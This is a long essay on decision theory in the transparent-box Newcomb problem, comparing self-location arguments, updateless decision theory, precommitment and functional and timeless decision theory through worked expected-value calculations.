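Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent in front of a simulated full box. If the copy one-boxes, the real agent later sees a million dollars too. If neither can tell which of the two it is, the agent doesn't need to forget what it saw. The proof that an agent facing a full box must one-box began by inferring that the large box is full because the agent sees $1,000,000 in it. That inference fails in a simulation, because the predictor hasn't filled the real box yet. A two-boxer can therefore see the million and take both boxes without contradiction if it is the simulation.

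The idea is older than the erasure approach. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites several writers who argued that a causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem should be unsure whether they are real or simulated, including Scott Aaronson in a 2005 blog post and Neal (2006) in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*.

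Treating yourself as possibly the simulation doesn't require backward causation. In *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post that reached the same idea independently, the predictor scans the agent and runs a copy, the copy chooses, the predictor settles its forecast, and then the real agent faces the boxes. The copy's choice causes the forecast in the ordinary way, and the real agent's choice has no effect on it. A commenter compared the agent to someone who knows they descend from a famous person but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild, which is a kind of uncertainty causal decision theory can handle.

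### The causal calculation

Let *q* be the agent's probability that it is the simulation, and suppose that it cares only about the real agent's money. If it is the real agent, the million is already in the box, and one-boxing costs it $1,000. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put the million in the real agent's box. The value of this depends on what the real agent does next. The causal calculation treats that as another person's choice.

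| Real agent's policy | Simulation one-boxes | Simulation two-boxes | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Rebel | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Take the smallest gain, $999,000. One-boxing is better if

*q* × $999,000 > (1 − *q*) × $1,000,

which holds when *q* is greater than 0.001. At *q* = 0.5, one-boxing is ahead by $499,000. For the closed box, Cooper and colleagues get $499,500, because there the simulation's choice adds the full $1,000,000. A real agent that can see an empty box can at least make sure of the $1,000.

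The value of *q* depends on what the agent expects to do. If it is sure it would one-box on seeing a full box, both the simulation and the real agent see a full box, and *q* is a half. If it is sure it would two-box, the real agent never sees a full box, so an agent that does see one must be the simulation, and *q* is 1. In both cases *q* is far above the threshold. Under the full-box rule the predictor simulates only a full box, so an agent that sees an empty box knows it is real and takes both boxes. This reasoning therefore turns a causal decision theorist into a conformist, who earns $1,000,000.

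Treating yourself as possibly the simulation also helps evidential decision theory. When the predictor was perfect, the theory could not assign a value to two-boxing on a full box because nobody ever did it, but a simulated agent can. An agent that two-boxes on a full box can now infer that it is the simulation and that the real agent will find an empty box, so two-boxing is worth at most $1,000, compared with $1,000,000 for one-boxing.

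### If the small box held $600,000

The result is less secure when the small box holds more. If it holds $600,000, one-boxing gains $400,000 if you are the simulation and costs $600,000 if you are the real agent. In general, *q* has to exceed the contents of the small box divided by $1,000,000, which is 0.6 in this case.

An agent that expects to one-box assigns a probability *q* of one half to being the simulation, so it concludes that it should take both boxes. An agent that expects to take both boxes is certain that it is the simulation, so it concludes that it should one-box. The agent's reasoning therefore contradicts whichever choice it expects to make, although agents who one-box on seeing a full box leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers leave with $600,000.

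Cooper and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent randomise. They prove that if a predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities, a causal agent with suitable beliefs about where it is can always endorse the plan that is best when chosen in advance. In the $600,000 case, that plan is to one-box on a full box with probability 5/6, for an average payoff of about $1,016,667. But their proof assumes that the simulation and the real agent draw their random numbers independently, so the predictor sometimes expects one-boxing when the real agent two-boxes. A perfect predictor would foresee the real agent's draw, so the plan would lose its advantage.

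The theorem's reasoning may also endorse bad plans. In their variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it accepts cooperating with probability 0.88, which is best, but also with probability 0.36, which is worst. They also show that no reasonable theory of such beliefs always works if a tiny change in the agent's probabilities can make the predictor's behaviour jump. For example, the predictor might fill the box for an agent certain to one-box but not for one 99.99% likely to. None of these limits affects the verdict when the small box holds the usual $1,000.

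### Whose money the simulation wants

The calculation assumes that a simulated agent cares about the real agent's payoff. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the argument may fail here. A simulated agent gets nothing from filling the real box, and the predictor may switch it off as soon as it has chosen. If the agent wants money only for itself, whichever of the two it turns out to be, then it has no reason to one-box if it is the simulation and gains $1,000 by two-boxing if it is real.

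The simulation doesn't need to care much about the real agent, though. At *q* = 0.5, one-boxing is still the better choice if the simulation values a dollar for the real agent at slightly more than a tenth of a cent for itself. Some goals don't raise the problem, since an agent that wants a particular bank balance to grow wants the same thing whether or not it is a simulation.

The post defends the assumption on the grounds that anyone designing an agent would want to build it this way. That is true, and it gives the designer, who is choosing in advance between kinds of agent, a reason to build this kind. But it doesn't give a selfish agent that already exists a reason to care about someone else's money.

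### The October 2019 post

About a month before Leong weakened "sees a full box" to include being simulated seeing one, Iain, a mathematician and software developer who posts as reavowed, objected to erasing the sight of the box. His post *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals* starts from the question "What would happen if I took action *a*?" and points out that "I" is ambiguous. In the comments, he says that his alternatives correspond to Leong's raw counterfactuals, but that people who explicitly consider that they may be in the predictor's simulation shouldn't have to forget seeing a full box. He had found no further discussion of a decision theory built on raw counterfactuals, and he asked for input partly because Leong seemed to be backing away from the idea.

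Iain wanted to avoid supposing that a program returns something it doesn't return. He would instead take a model of the world, find every part that provably behaves the same as the agent's program, replace each one with a program that simply returns the act being evaluated, and see what the altered model yields. In the open-box problem, this changes both the simulation and the real agent, so the method favors one-boxing.

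A commenter thought this was the old problem of logical counterfactuals again. On the commenter's reading, we may first rewrite the world as any equivalent program and then replace the agent wherever it appears by name. Iain replied that this would allow any answer. Suppose 1 means one-boxing, 2 means two-boxing, and the agent returns 1. We can disguise the agent's code everywhere it matters, then add *x* × (agent − 1) to the winnings. The extra term is zero, so the rewritten world is equivalent to the original. But if we now replace the named agent with a program that returns 2, the winnings change by *x*, which can be any number. This is another form of the spurious counterfactual in the five-and-ten problem. Iain's own version rules out the rewriting and also replaces the disguised copies.

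The commenter then asked what would count as a copy if the world were a grid of cells switching on and off, with computers built from them. Iain agreed that this was a deep problem and said he hadn't solved it, but he added that functional decision theory faced it too. An agent wondering whether it is a simulation also needs some answer, since it has to know which processes it might be.

*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* later applies the self-location argument directly to the open boxes. It considers whether an agent needs something like updateless decision theory to get the million. It finds no clear answer in precommitment, but suggests that uncertainty about which agent one is works for both causal and evidential theorists. If the predictor tests the agent's response to both states of the box, there are two simulated agents and one real one, so the essay gives a two-thirds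 chance of being in a simulation. But an agent looking at a full box can rule out being the simulation that faces an empty one, so if it is sure it will one-box, the figure should be a half. The difference is harmless because both figures are far above the threshold of 0.001.

The author's main doubt was whether agents following these theories would realise that they make the same choice in the simulation as in reality. The causal calculation doesn't depend on their realising this, because one-boxing as the simulation gains at least $999,000 whatever the real agent does.

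### Predictors that don't run the agent

If the predictor only studies the agent's code, or reasons about people in general, it runs no simulation that the agent could be. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* responds that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator, because if it could not simulate some process in the agent's head, the agent could use that process to choose and so defeat the prediction. This argument is plausible for an agent trying to be unpredictable, but less so for one whose choice is obvious, since a friend can often tell what you will order at a restaurant without simulating your brain.

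But the agent doesn't have to be sure that the predictor uses simulations. Suppose the predictor runs one with probability *r* and otherwise reaches an equally accurate forecast by other means. Philosophers disagree about what probability *q* an agent that expects to one-box should assign to being the simulation. "Halfers" keep the probability *r* that there is a simulation and split it evenly between the simulated and real agents, which gives *q* = *r*/2. "Thirders" count the expected number of agents in each position, which gives *q* = *r*/(1 + *r*). If the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate, halfers say a quarter and thirders say a third. On either view, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if *r* is above 0.002.

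But *r* can be zero, for example when an honest predictor tells the agent that the agent is real. The predictor must have made its forecast without simulating the agent's response to this message, because it would have had to tell the simulation the same thing, which would be a lie. A causal decision theorist who believes the message would take both boxes if it saw that the large one was full, so the predictor leaves that box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

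Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even if nobody simulates it. Whether an agent should think it could be something else may depend only on how that thing behaves, and an accurate prediction always matches the agent's act. They also don't require the other thing to have the same experiences as the agent. Twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma who wear different-coloured shoes may each still have to give some credence to being the other, because otherwise causal decision theory may miss the best plan.

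This covers many more cases, but it gives up much of what made the argument attractive. An ordinary person can be unsure whether they are in a convincing simulation, but it is much harder to see how someone looking at their own red shoes could be unsure whether they are the twin in blue ones, or how an agent could be a line in a predictor's notes. The main reason to hold these beliefs seems to be that they lead to the right plan, and a two-boxer doesn't agree that the plan is right for someone looking at a million dollars.

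### Is a simulation of you really you?

Leong rejected the self-location argument because a predictor may need to copy only part of a mind. In the comments on his November post, he went further and argued that an accurate simulation must make the same choices as the real agent in decision problems but could otherwise be completely different. It could even be an "anti-rational" agent with the opposite goals, since an agent that hates money and always picks what it likes least behaves just like one that loves money and picks what it likes best. Such a simulation wouldn't want the real agent to be rich.

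A commenter replied that this is like describing a sphere as an inside-out sphere whose surface has moved inwards by twice the radius. The description is accurate, but it makes a simple object look complicated. The comparison is a good reason to expect a simulation to have the agent's goals, though it doesn't prove that every simulation must.

Suppose instead that the simulation has no experiences. An agent that feels the cold air in the room might conclude that it is real and take both boxes. That inference may be sound for the real agent. But if the agent's experiences lead it to take both boxes, an accurate simulation has to output the same choice, so the predictor leaves the box empty and an agent disposed to reason this way never sees a real million.

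Leong was taking the view of the outside observer he had described in January, who can tell whether an agent is in a simulation. He didn't claim that the agent itself can tell. He gave the example of selling someone a CD as autographed by Michael Jackson when he had forged the signature himself. Even if the forgery matched the real signature atom for atom, he would still have lied, and someone with a full description of the universe could see who signed the CD.

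The commenter answered that no sharp line separates an agent from an accurate copy. We could replace someone's neurons one at a time with tiny machines, move the result into software, and then gradually stop running the software and prove theorems about it instead. The commenter said decision theory can't have one rule for dogs and another for everything else, because some things are borderline dogs. Likewise, anyone who wants different rules for agents and their simulations should supply either a cutoff or a measure of how simulated something is, and explain how the theory would use it. Leong replied that he objected only to assuming that every simulation of you is you. He allowed that some might be, in some sense, and thought a fuzzy boundary was compatible with his view.

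Two ends of a spectrum can differ even without a sharp line between them. Midnight isn't day, though nobody can say exactly when day becomes night, and a page of theorems about an agent probably isn't someone wondering where they are. The self-location argument requires that the agent can't rule out being the simulation, which Leong grants, and that the simulation wants the real agent to have the money, but the two don't have to be the same person.

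Leong's observer, who knows which agent is real, can still say that the real agent, having found the million, would have been $1,000 richer if it had taken both boxes while the simulated agent took only one. The real agent can't use this information because it doesn't know that it is real.

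## Updateless decision theory and choosing a policy in advance

An agent that knows it is real can still have a reason to leave the $1,000 if it chooses by the probabilities it held before it looked. Updateless decision theory makes this a general rule. The agent works out which policy was best before it observed anything, then does what that policy prescribes for what it now sees. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, published the idea on the forum Less Wrong on 13 August 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, although the name came later.

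The rule amounts to choosing the strategy with the greatest "unconditional" expected utility (AlephNeil, 2010, *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*). Suppose that reaching town is worth 10 to Parfit's hitchhiker, the fare costs 1, and staying in the desert is worth 0. If he takes it as given that he is in town, he compares 9 for paying with 10 for not paying, but if he takes nothing as given, he compares 9 with 0, because a driver who predicts perfectly leaves non-payers in the desert.

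### How the theory picks an act

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that can read its own source code, S. The algorithm receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the physical world as a program too, one that runs S somewhere inside it. If S returns Y on input X, then every part of the world that runs S on X, or a different program with the same outputs, also gets Y. The algorithm works out what would follow from each possible output and returns the one whose results it likes best.

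This procedure does not update on X. The agent may ignore a possible world only if that world never runs S on X and doesn't depend on what S would return. Suppose X is the sight of a full box. An agent that updates drops every world in which the box is empty. Dai's agent has to keep those worlds, because the predictor in them has predicted how S responds to a full box, and what happens there depends on that response.

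Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100 and the coin lands heads, so paying leaves it with nothing. But before the toss, if the predictor is perfect, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, while a policy of refusing is worth $100, so the updateless agent pays. Most people will find this harder to accept than one-boxing on a full box, since the one-boxer at least leaves with a million dollars.

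### One output or the whole map

McAllister (2011) formalizes the two versions of Dai's theory in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Let E be a possible history of the world and U(E) its value to the agent. Let M be the agent's "mathematical intuition", Dai's term for a function that gives the probability of each history if the agent behaves in a certain way. The sums run over all histories E.

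- **First version (UDT1):** on receiving X, return the output Y with the highest Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).
- **Second version (UDT1.1):** choose the input-output map *f* with the highest Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E), and only then look at X and return *f*(X).

An input-output map is a policy. The second version evaluates policies directly, while the first evaluates one entry of the map at a time and relies on M for beliefs about the other entries.

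Dai added the second version in February 2010 to fix a fault in the first. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the inputs "1" and "2" and earn money only if one answers A and the other B. An agent that considers only its answer to "1" has no reason to prefer either letter, but one that considers whole maps from inputs to answers can choose "A on 1, B on 2". If both copies run the same calculation and break ties in the same way, they settle on the same map and get paid.

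### Expected values with a fallible predictor

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p* about how the agent would respond to a full box, whatever the agent's policy. Under the full-box rule, the four policies have these expected values:

| Policy | Expected value | At *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformist | *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One-boxer | *p* × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
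| Two-boxer | (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 + *p* × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Rebel | (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The updateless agent is therefore a conformist. It takes only the large box when it sees the million, and it takes both boxes when the large one is empty, because its response to an empty box does not affect the prediction.

The conformist and the two-boxer earn the same when

999,000*p* + 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*,

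which gives *p* = 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.50025. With the box closed, one-boxing needed an accuracy of 0.5005. The open box needs slightly less because the conformist can see when the predictor has left it empty and collect the $1,000.

The calculation also works when the predictor is perfect, because it multiplies by the probability of seeing a full box and never divides by it. A two-boxer's response to a full box therefore gets a weight of zero. At *p* = 1 the one-boxer and the conformist tie at $1,000,000, since neither ever sees an empty box. If the predictor has any chance of error, the conformist does better.

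AlephNeil remarks that in the closed-box problem, one-boxing is best if you condition on nothing, but two-boxing is best if you condition on the prediction. Opening the box matters so much to other theories because a transparent box reveals the prediction, and an agent that updates can't avoid conditioning on it.

### One-boxing on an empty box

Under the either-way rule, the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to one-box whether the box is full or empty. Let *p* now be the probability that this prediction is correct. When *p* is 0.99, the one-boxer averages $990,000, the two-boxer $11,000, the conformist $10,990 and the rebel $10,010. The best policy is to one-box in both cases.

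So one time in a hundred, the updateless agent finds the large box empty, takes only that box, and gives up the $1,000 in the other. It knows that the predictor has misjudged it and that it won't get the million. As in counterfactual mugging, it accepts a loss in this world because of what the same policy earns in others. If it took the $1,000 here, it would be a conformist, and this predictor nearly always leaves conformists an empty box.

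An agent using the first version of the theory can miss this policy. Suppose it expects that it would two-box on seeing an empty box. When it sees a full box, it calculates that one-boxing is worth $10,990 and two-boxing $11,000, so it two-boxes. Suppose it also expects that it would two-box on seeing a full box. When it sees an empty box, it calculates that one-boxing is worth $10,010 and two-boxing $11,000, so it two-boxes again. Each expectation supports the other, and the agent averages $11,000. Expecting to one-box in both cases would have been just as stable, and the agent would have averaged $990,000. A first-version agent with a good enough M would have the right expectations, but McAllister's definition doesn't guarantee them. An agent using the second version compares the four maps and picks the best.

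### Forgetting and not updating

When a commenter asked Leong how erasure differed from an updateless approach, he correctly answered that the updateless theory takes for granted which choices go with which predictions. The two approaches also differ in other ways.

Both erasure and Dai's updateless decision theory set aside the sight of the million before comparing options. Erasure has no rule for dropping that fact rather than the predictor's accuracy. Dai's theory leaves less to choose, because it treats the sight of the box as an input and evaluates policies without using that input. The fill rule and the predictor's accuracy are part of the world program, so they stay. Of the three ways to make two-boxing possible, only the one that favours one-boxing remains.

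The updateless agent also regains the use of its observation. An agent that had really forgotten what was in the box would face the closed problem, where it can average at most $990,000. The conformist averages $10 more because it still uses what it sees to decide what to do with an empty box.

In other problems, the best action depends almost entirely on the observation. Dai describes an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent states a probability that the next ball is red, sees the ball, and repeats this until the urn is empty, with a score that rewards accuracy. The best policy starts at 1/2 and answers 4/9 after one red ball, as an agent that updates would. Choosing a policy in advance and updating lead to different actions when something in the world depends on how the agent would respond to an observation it may not make.

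Leong's answer is still a fair criticism. M contains all the links between choices and predictions, and McAllister notes that Dai doesn't specify how the mathematical intuition works. A two-boxer could supply an M in which the box is full with some fixed probability *c*, whatever the agent's policy. The two-boxer's policy then beats the conformist's by *c* × $1,000, and the updateless agent takes both boxes. Choosing a policy in advance leads to one-boxing only if the prediction varies with the policy.

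### Binding oneself beforehand

An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory can sometimes get the same result by precommitting. Suppose it deposits $1,001 with a third party who will return the money unless the agent takes both boxes when the large one is full. Taking both boxes when the large one is full then leaves the agent with $1,001,000 − $1,001 = $999,999, a dollar less than the $1,000,000 it gets from one-boxing. If a 99% accurate predictor takes the deposit into account, the agent's average payoff rises from $11,000 to $990,010, so the arrangement is worth up to $979,010 to the agent.

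Whether the agent would make the deposit depends on when it gets the chance:

| Chance to bind itself | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Binds itself | Binds itself |
| After the prediction, before looking | Doesn't | Binds itself |
| After seeing the million | Doesn't | Doesn't |

Before the prediction, making the deposit helps cause the predictor to put the million in the box. After the prediction, a causal agent sees no benefit in the deposit, which might cost it $1,000. An evidential agent still favors making the deposit, because doing so is good evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Once either agent has looked in the box, the deposit can only lose it money.

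*Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in Less Wrong's reference pages, describes the same pattern in counterfactual mugging. Causal and evidential agents refuse to pay when the predictor asks, even though they would have seen the value of committing to pay beforehand. The entry calls this dynamic inconsistency and adds that an artificial agent with this trait has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

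Even an agent that can rewrite itself won't necessarily become updateless. A causal agent that rewrites itself today, for causal reasons, gains only from predictions made after the change. It would adopt a rule that one-boxes if the predictor studies it tomorrow but two-boxes if the predictor studied it yesterday. An agent might also see the million before learning the rule for filling the box, and so have no chance to bind itself in advance. An updateless agent one-boxes in both cases, provided that it evaluates policies using probabilities that don't take into account what it saw in the box, even if it never held exactly those probabilities.

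### Leaving money in plain sight

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes the familiar two-boxer's objection that the extra $1,000 is guaranteed, so taking it is rational even if one-boxers end up richer. On this view, the updateless calculation shows which policy it would have been good to have, but not that someone who can see both boxes should follow that policy.

One reply appeals to consistency. The reference entry compares the agent who abandons its plan to someone with hyperbolic discounting, who weights immediate rewards so heavily that he predictably breaks his own plans. He intends to start saving next month, then spends the money when the month comes. But his preferences shift without his learning anything new. The agent at the boxes has learned that the million is there, and changing a plan in the light of new information is usually sensible. This information is unusual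 because the agent can expect to be poorer for having it, which is why an evidential agent would pay to avoid looking. A two-boxer can accept that this is a reason to regret the situation and still take both boxes.

AlephNeil's reply assumes that there is no objective present moment, that no self persists through time, that a person doesn't differ in principle from an automaton with the same functions, and that every outcome of a random event happens in some parallel universe. If all this is true, the predictor's forecast is in effect another move by the same player, and a player who knows that it moves twice should choose the pair of moves that pays best. A two-boxer can reject any of these assumptions. An updateless theorist can too, because the expected values in the table don't depend on them. But without the assumptions, those values don't explain why someone looking at a million dollars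 should care about the average payoff.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* gives up the claim that the reason comes from decision theory. It suggests thinking of the agent as cooperating with its past self, and argues that this makes the same recommendations easier to accept. The agent can then agree with Schwarz that two-boxing pays $1,000 more and still leave the money, much as someone might repay a loan that the lender has forgotten. This seems to describe how many people feel about paying Parfit's driver. It is less convincing for an agent that cares only about money, like the one in the original problem, and it is harder to apply when the past self had never heard of the boxes and so had no wishes about them.

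### Which probabilities count as the prior

An agent that ranks policies by its earlier probabilities has to settle which earlier time to use. The table uses the agent's probabilities from after it has heard the rules and before it looks. But the agent also learned the rules by observation, and Leong counted them as observations in his work on perfect predictors.

Going further back does little harm if it only makes the agent less sure that the predictor is reliable. Suppose the agent initially thinks the predictor is probably a fraud who fills the box by tossing a coin, but gives probability *g* to the predictor being genuine and 99% accurate. The expected values depend only on the average accuracy, 0.5 + 0.49*g*, which exceeds 0.50025 as long as *g* is more than about 1 in 2,000. Even a committed sceptic should therefore adopt the conformist's policy.

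It does far more harm if the agent also thinks it might meet a predictor that rewards two-boxers. Some such predictors cause no trouble. If one announces that it fills the box only for people who would take both, the announcement is part of the input, and the best policy has a separate entry for it. Newcomb's Revenge is harder, because the demon there pays people for what they would do in front of the open boxes. Let *w* be the prior probability of meeting the open boxes and 1 − *w* that of meeting the Revenge, and let both predictors be perfect. Then one-boxing on a full box is worth

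*w* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *w*) × $1,000,

and two-boxing on it is worth

*w* × $1,000 + (1 − *w*) × $1,001,000.

These are the formulas for the conformist and the two-boxer, with *w* in place of *p*. An even chance of meeting the Revenge therefore gives the same expected payoffs as a predictor that tosses a coin, so the updateless agent takes both boxes.

People often reply that other puzzles are irrelevant because this one puts us in front of the open boxes. That is right for an agent that updates on which puzzle it faces, but an updateless agent can ignore the other puzzles only if its prior is set after it has learned this. Dai's rule for ignoring worlds doesn't exclude the Revenge demon's world, because the demon asks how the agent would respond to this same input, so that world depends on the agent's output. The agent one-boxes if its prior is set after it learns which puzzle it faces.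 Otherwise, it has to estimate how common each kind of predictor is, and the theory doesn't supply those frequencies.

A comment under Dai's original post suggests that an agent's prior should be whatever its creator believed when writing the code. The agent should return the output its creator would have listed for the input it received, given unlimited time to write a table of the best output for every input. Another reader jokingly called this "pass the buck" decision theory, and it does leave open where the creator's own probabilities should come from. People don't have such a creator. The beliefs they held as children are a poor basis for a lifelong policy, and it isn't clear what an idealised version of those beliefs would include.

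The prior may also have to leave out facts that the agent could in principle calculate. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* modifies the open-box problem so that the predictor also computes whether some very distant digit of pi is zero, to which the agent can only assign a probability of 0.1. Suppose the predictor fills the large box if either it expects the agent to one-box on seeing that box full or the digit is zero, but not both. Suppose also that the agent will receive a billion dollars if the digit is zero.

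An agent may update on seeing the full box and treat the prediction as depending on its choice. It then reasons that if it two-boxes, the predictor expected that, so the box can be full only because the digit is zero. It therefore takes both boxes to make a digit of pi come out as zero. The updateless agent avoids this mistake because, by its prior, the digit has a 10% chance of being zero whatever it does, so the billion adds the same $100 million to the expected value of every policy. Excluding that amount, and assuming the agent takes both boxes when the large one is empty, one-boxing on a full box has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,100. Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. This reasoning works only if the agent keeps treating the digit as uncertain. If it had a fast enough computer, it would have to decide whether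 to use the digit's true value or set it aside, as it does the sight of the full box.

### Dai's later doubts

Dai has since become much less confident. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he is unsure "whether UDT is even on the right track". He thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might have interested more academic philosophers by presenting this line of thought as a source of new puzzles rather than a clear advance. He lists several problems he was trying to solve before he mostly stopped working on decision theory. As far as he knows, nobody has definitively solved any of them.

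One difficulty concerns agents that care specifically about themselves. In McAllister's formulas, U assigns a value to a whole history, and nothing in a history marks one person as "me". The theory therefore assumes that the agent has no desires of the form "I should be rich, whoever I turn out to be". Dai thinks people seem to have such desires but doesn't know what to do about them. The same difficulty arose with the selfish simulation, which saw no point in filling the real agent's box.

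Another problem is the order in which an agent thinks. In a commitment race, each side gains by binding itself before it considers what the other will do, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. An agent that sets aside even mathematical facts, such as the digit of pi, can in effect commit before it has worked out how others will respond. If every agent does this, their commitments may conflict and leave them all worse off, as when both drivers throw away their steering wheels and crash. Dai says it isn't clear how to make the most obvious form of this "logical updatelessness" work.

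A third case weakens the argument that one-boxers are right because they end up richer. Suppose that 90% of a population is updateless and 10% follows causal decision theory, that nobody can tell who is who, and that random pairs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The updateless players cooperate, because most of their opponents choose as they do, and they average 2.7. The causal players defect and average 4.6. They do well only because they are rare, since a population of only causal players would average 1. Still, anyone who judges a decision theory by its followers' earnings has to specify the population in which those earnings are compared.

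Dai also points out that the theory gives the agent its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, which makes the link between its choice and a prediction a well-defined mathematical question. A person standing in front of the boxes has no such access to their own brain. They can't prove anything about what a predictor would conclude from studying it, and can only guess how closely the prediction follows their choice. Even for an agent that can read its own code, Dai's open problems include how to define logical counterfactuals and whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions.

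## Functional decision theory and varying the decision function's output

Functional decision theory is built on logical counterfactuals, which Dai had listed as an open problem. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed the theory in 2017. They treat a choice as the output of a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. The agent asks what would follow if this function returned "one-box" and what would follow if it returned "two-box". In each case, every process that computes the function would give the same output, including an accurate prediction. Dai's theory contains the same idea, but Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a relative of causal decision theory and give it a formula.

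### What depends on a function

If a working calculator shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, another on the opposite side of the globe will almost certainly show it too, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. An agent and its predictor are related in this way, whether the predictor keeps its model of the agent in its head, on scratch paper or in a computer. A poor model weakens the dependence but does not remove it.

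Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris shows would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

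The distinction lets a functional agent one-box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the Smoking Lesion problem, because the predictor, unlike the lesion, reasons about the agent's decision. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested showing the difference by asking which binding commitments a causal decision theorist would accept. If offered the chance before the prediction, she would eagerly commit to one-boxing, but even before the cancer spreads, she would refuse to commit to giving up smoking.

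The formula is:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Here *P* is the agent's probability distribution, *x* its observation, *V* the payoff and E the expected value. *G* is a graph of which variables depend on which. The second "FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" is a variable in the agent's model that represents the output of this same calculation. The operator "do" sets that variable to *a* and recalculates only the variables that depend on it in *G*.

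In the same notation, a causal agent maximises E(*V* | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*), so it varies its physical act and conditions on what it sees. A functional agent instead varies the output of its function and uses what it sees only to select which output to vary.

### In front of a full box

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent sees the million. The agent varies its decision function's output for the input "full". Let *q* be the probability the agent assigns to taking both boxes if the large one were empty.

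- **One-box:** 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*
- **Two-box:** 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whatever *q* is. The agent takes both boxes when the large one is empty, so *q* is 1, and the expected payoffs are the conformist's $990,010 and the two-boxer's $11,000. The calculation also works with a perfect predictor, as it does in Dai's theory.

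Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of functional decision theory that varies the whole policy, but they think the difference matters only when several agents are involved. The either-way rule looks like an exception, unless the predictor counts as a second agent. Under that rule, someone who varies one output at a time can go wrong in the same way as the first version of Dai's theory.

A two-boxer will say that the small box adds $1,000 whatever the large one contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that changing the act while keeping the prediction fixed is like asking what would happen if a working calculator showed 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the true sum stayed the same. Each theory imagines alternatives differently, so "better whatever the rest of the world is like" means something different under each. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that this kind of argument can't decide between the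 theories, and they rely instead on the functional agent's higher earnings.

They also argue from the value of information. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. An evidential agent breaks this rule by paying for a blindfold. A functional agent would never pay for one, because on average she gains the conformist's extra $10 by looking. But this argument doesn't count against causal decision theory here, because a causal agent loses nothing by looking.

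### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory (2010) also varies the output of the agent's computation, but it first updates on what the agent sees. An agent that sees the million accepts that the box is full and infers that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. It then asks what would have happened if its computation had returned "two-box". The prediction depends on that output, so the predictor would have foreseen two-boxing and left the box empty. The agent compares $1,000,000 with about $1,000 and leaves the small box.

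Updating therefore doesn't always lead to two-boxing. It depends on whether the agent, after updating, lets the observation change when it imagines a different output. The timeless agent does, along with everything else that depends on its output. An agent that imagined a different output but kept the box full would value two-boxing at $1,001,000.

Timeless and functional agents choose differently in counterfactual mugging. The coin has landed heads, and the agent's computation doesn't affect it, so the coin is still heads in every alternative the timeless agent considers. Paying would only lose the agent $100, so it refuses. A functional agent never conditions on heads, so it pays.

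In front of the full box, though, both evaluate two-boxing by imagining that the box is empty, even though they can see a million dollars in it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and compare such alternatives to notes on scratch paper, so an agent that imagines an empty box doesn't believe that the box is empty. This means the agent isn't deluded, but it doesn't explain why an agent who knows what is in the box should base its choice on an imagined empty one.

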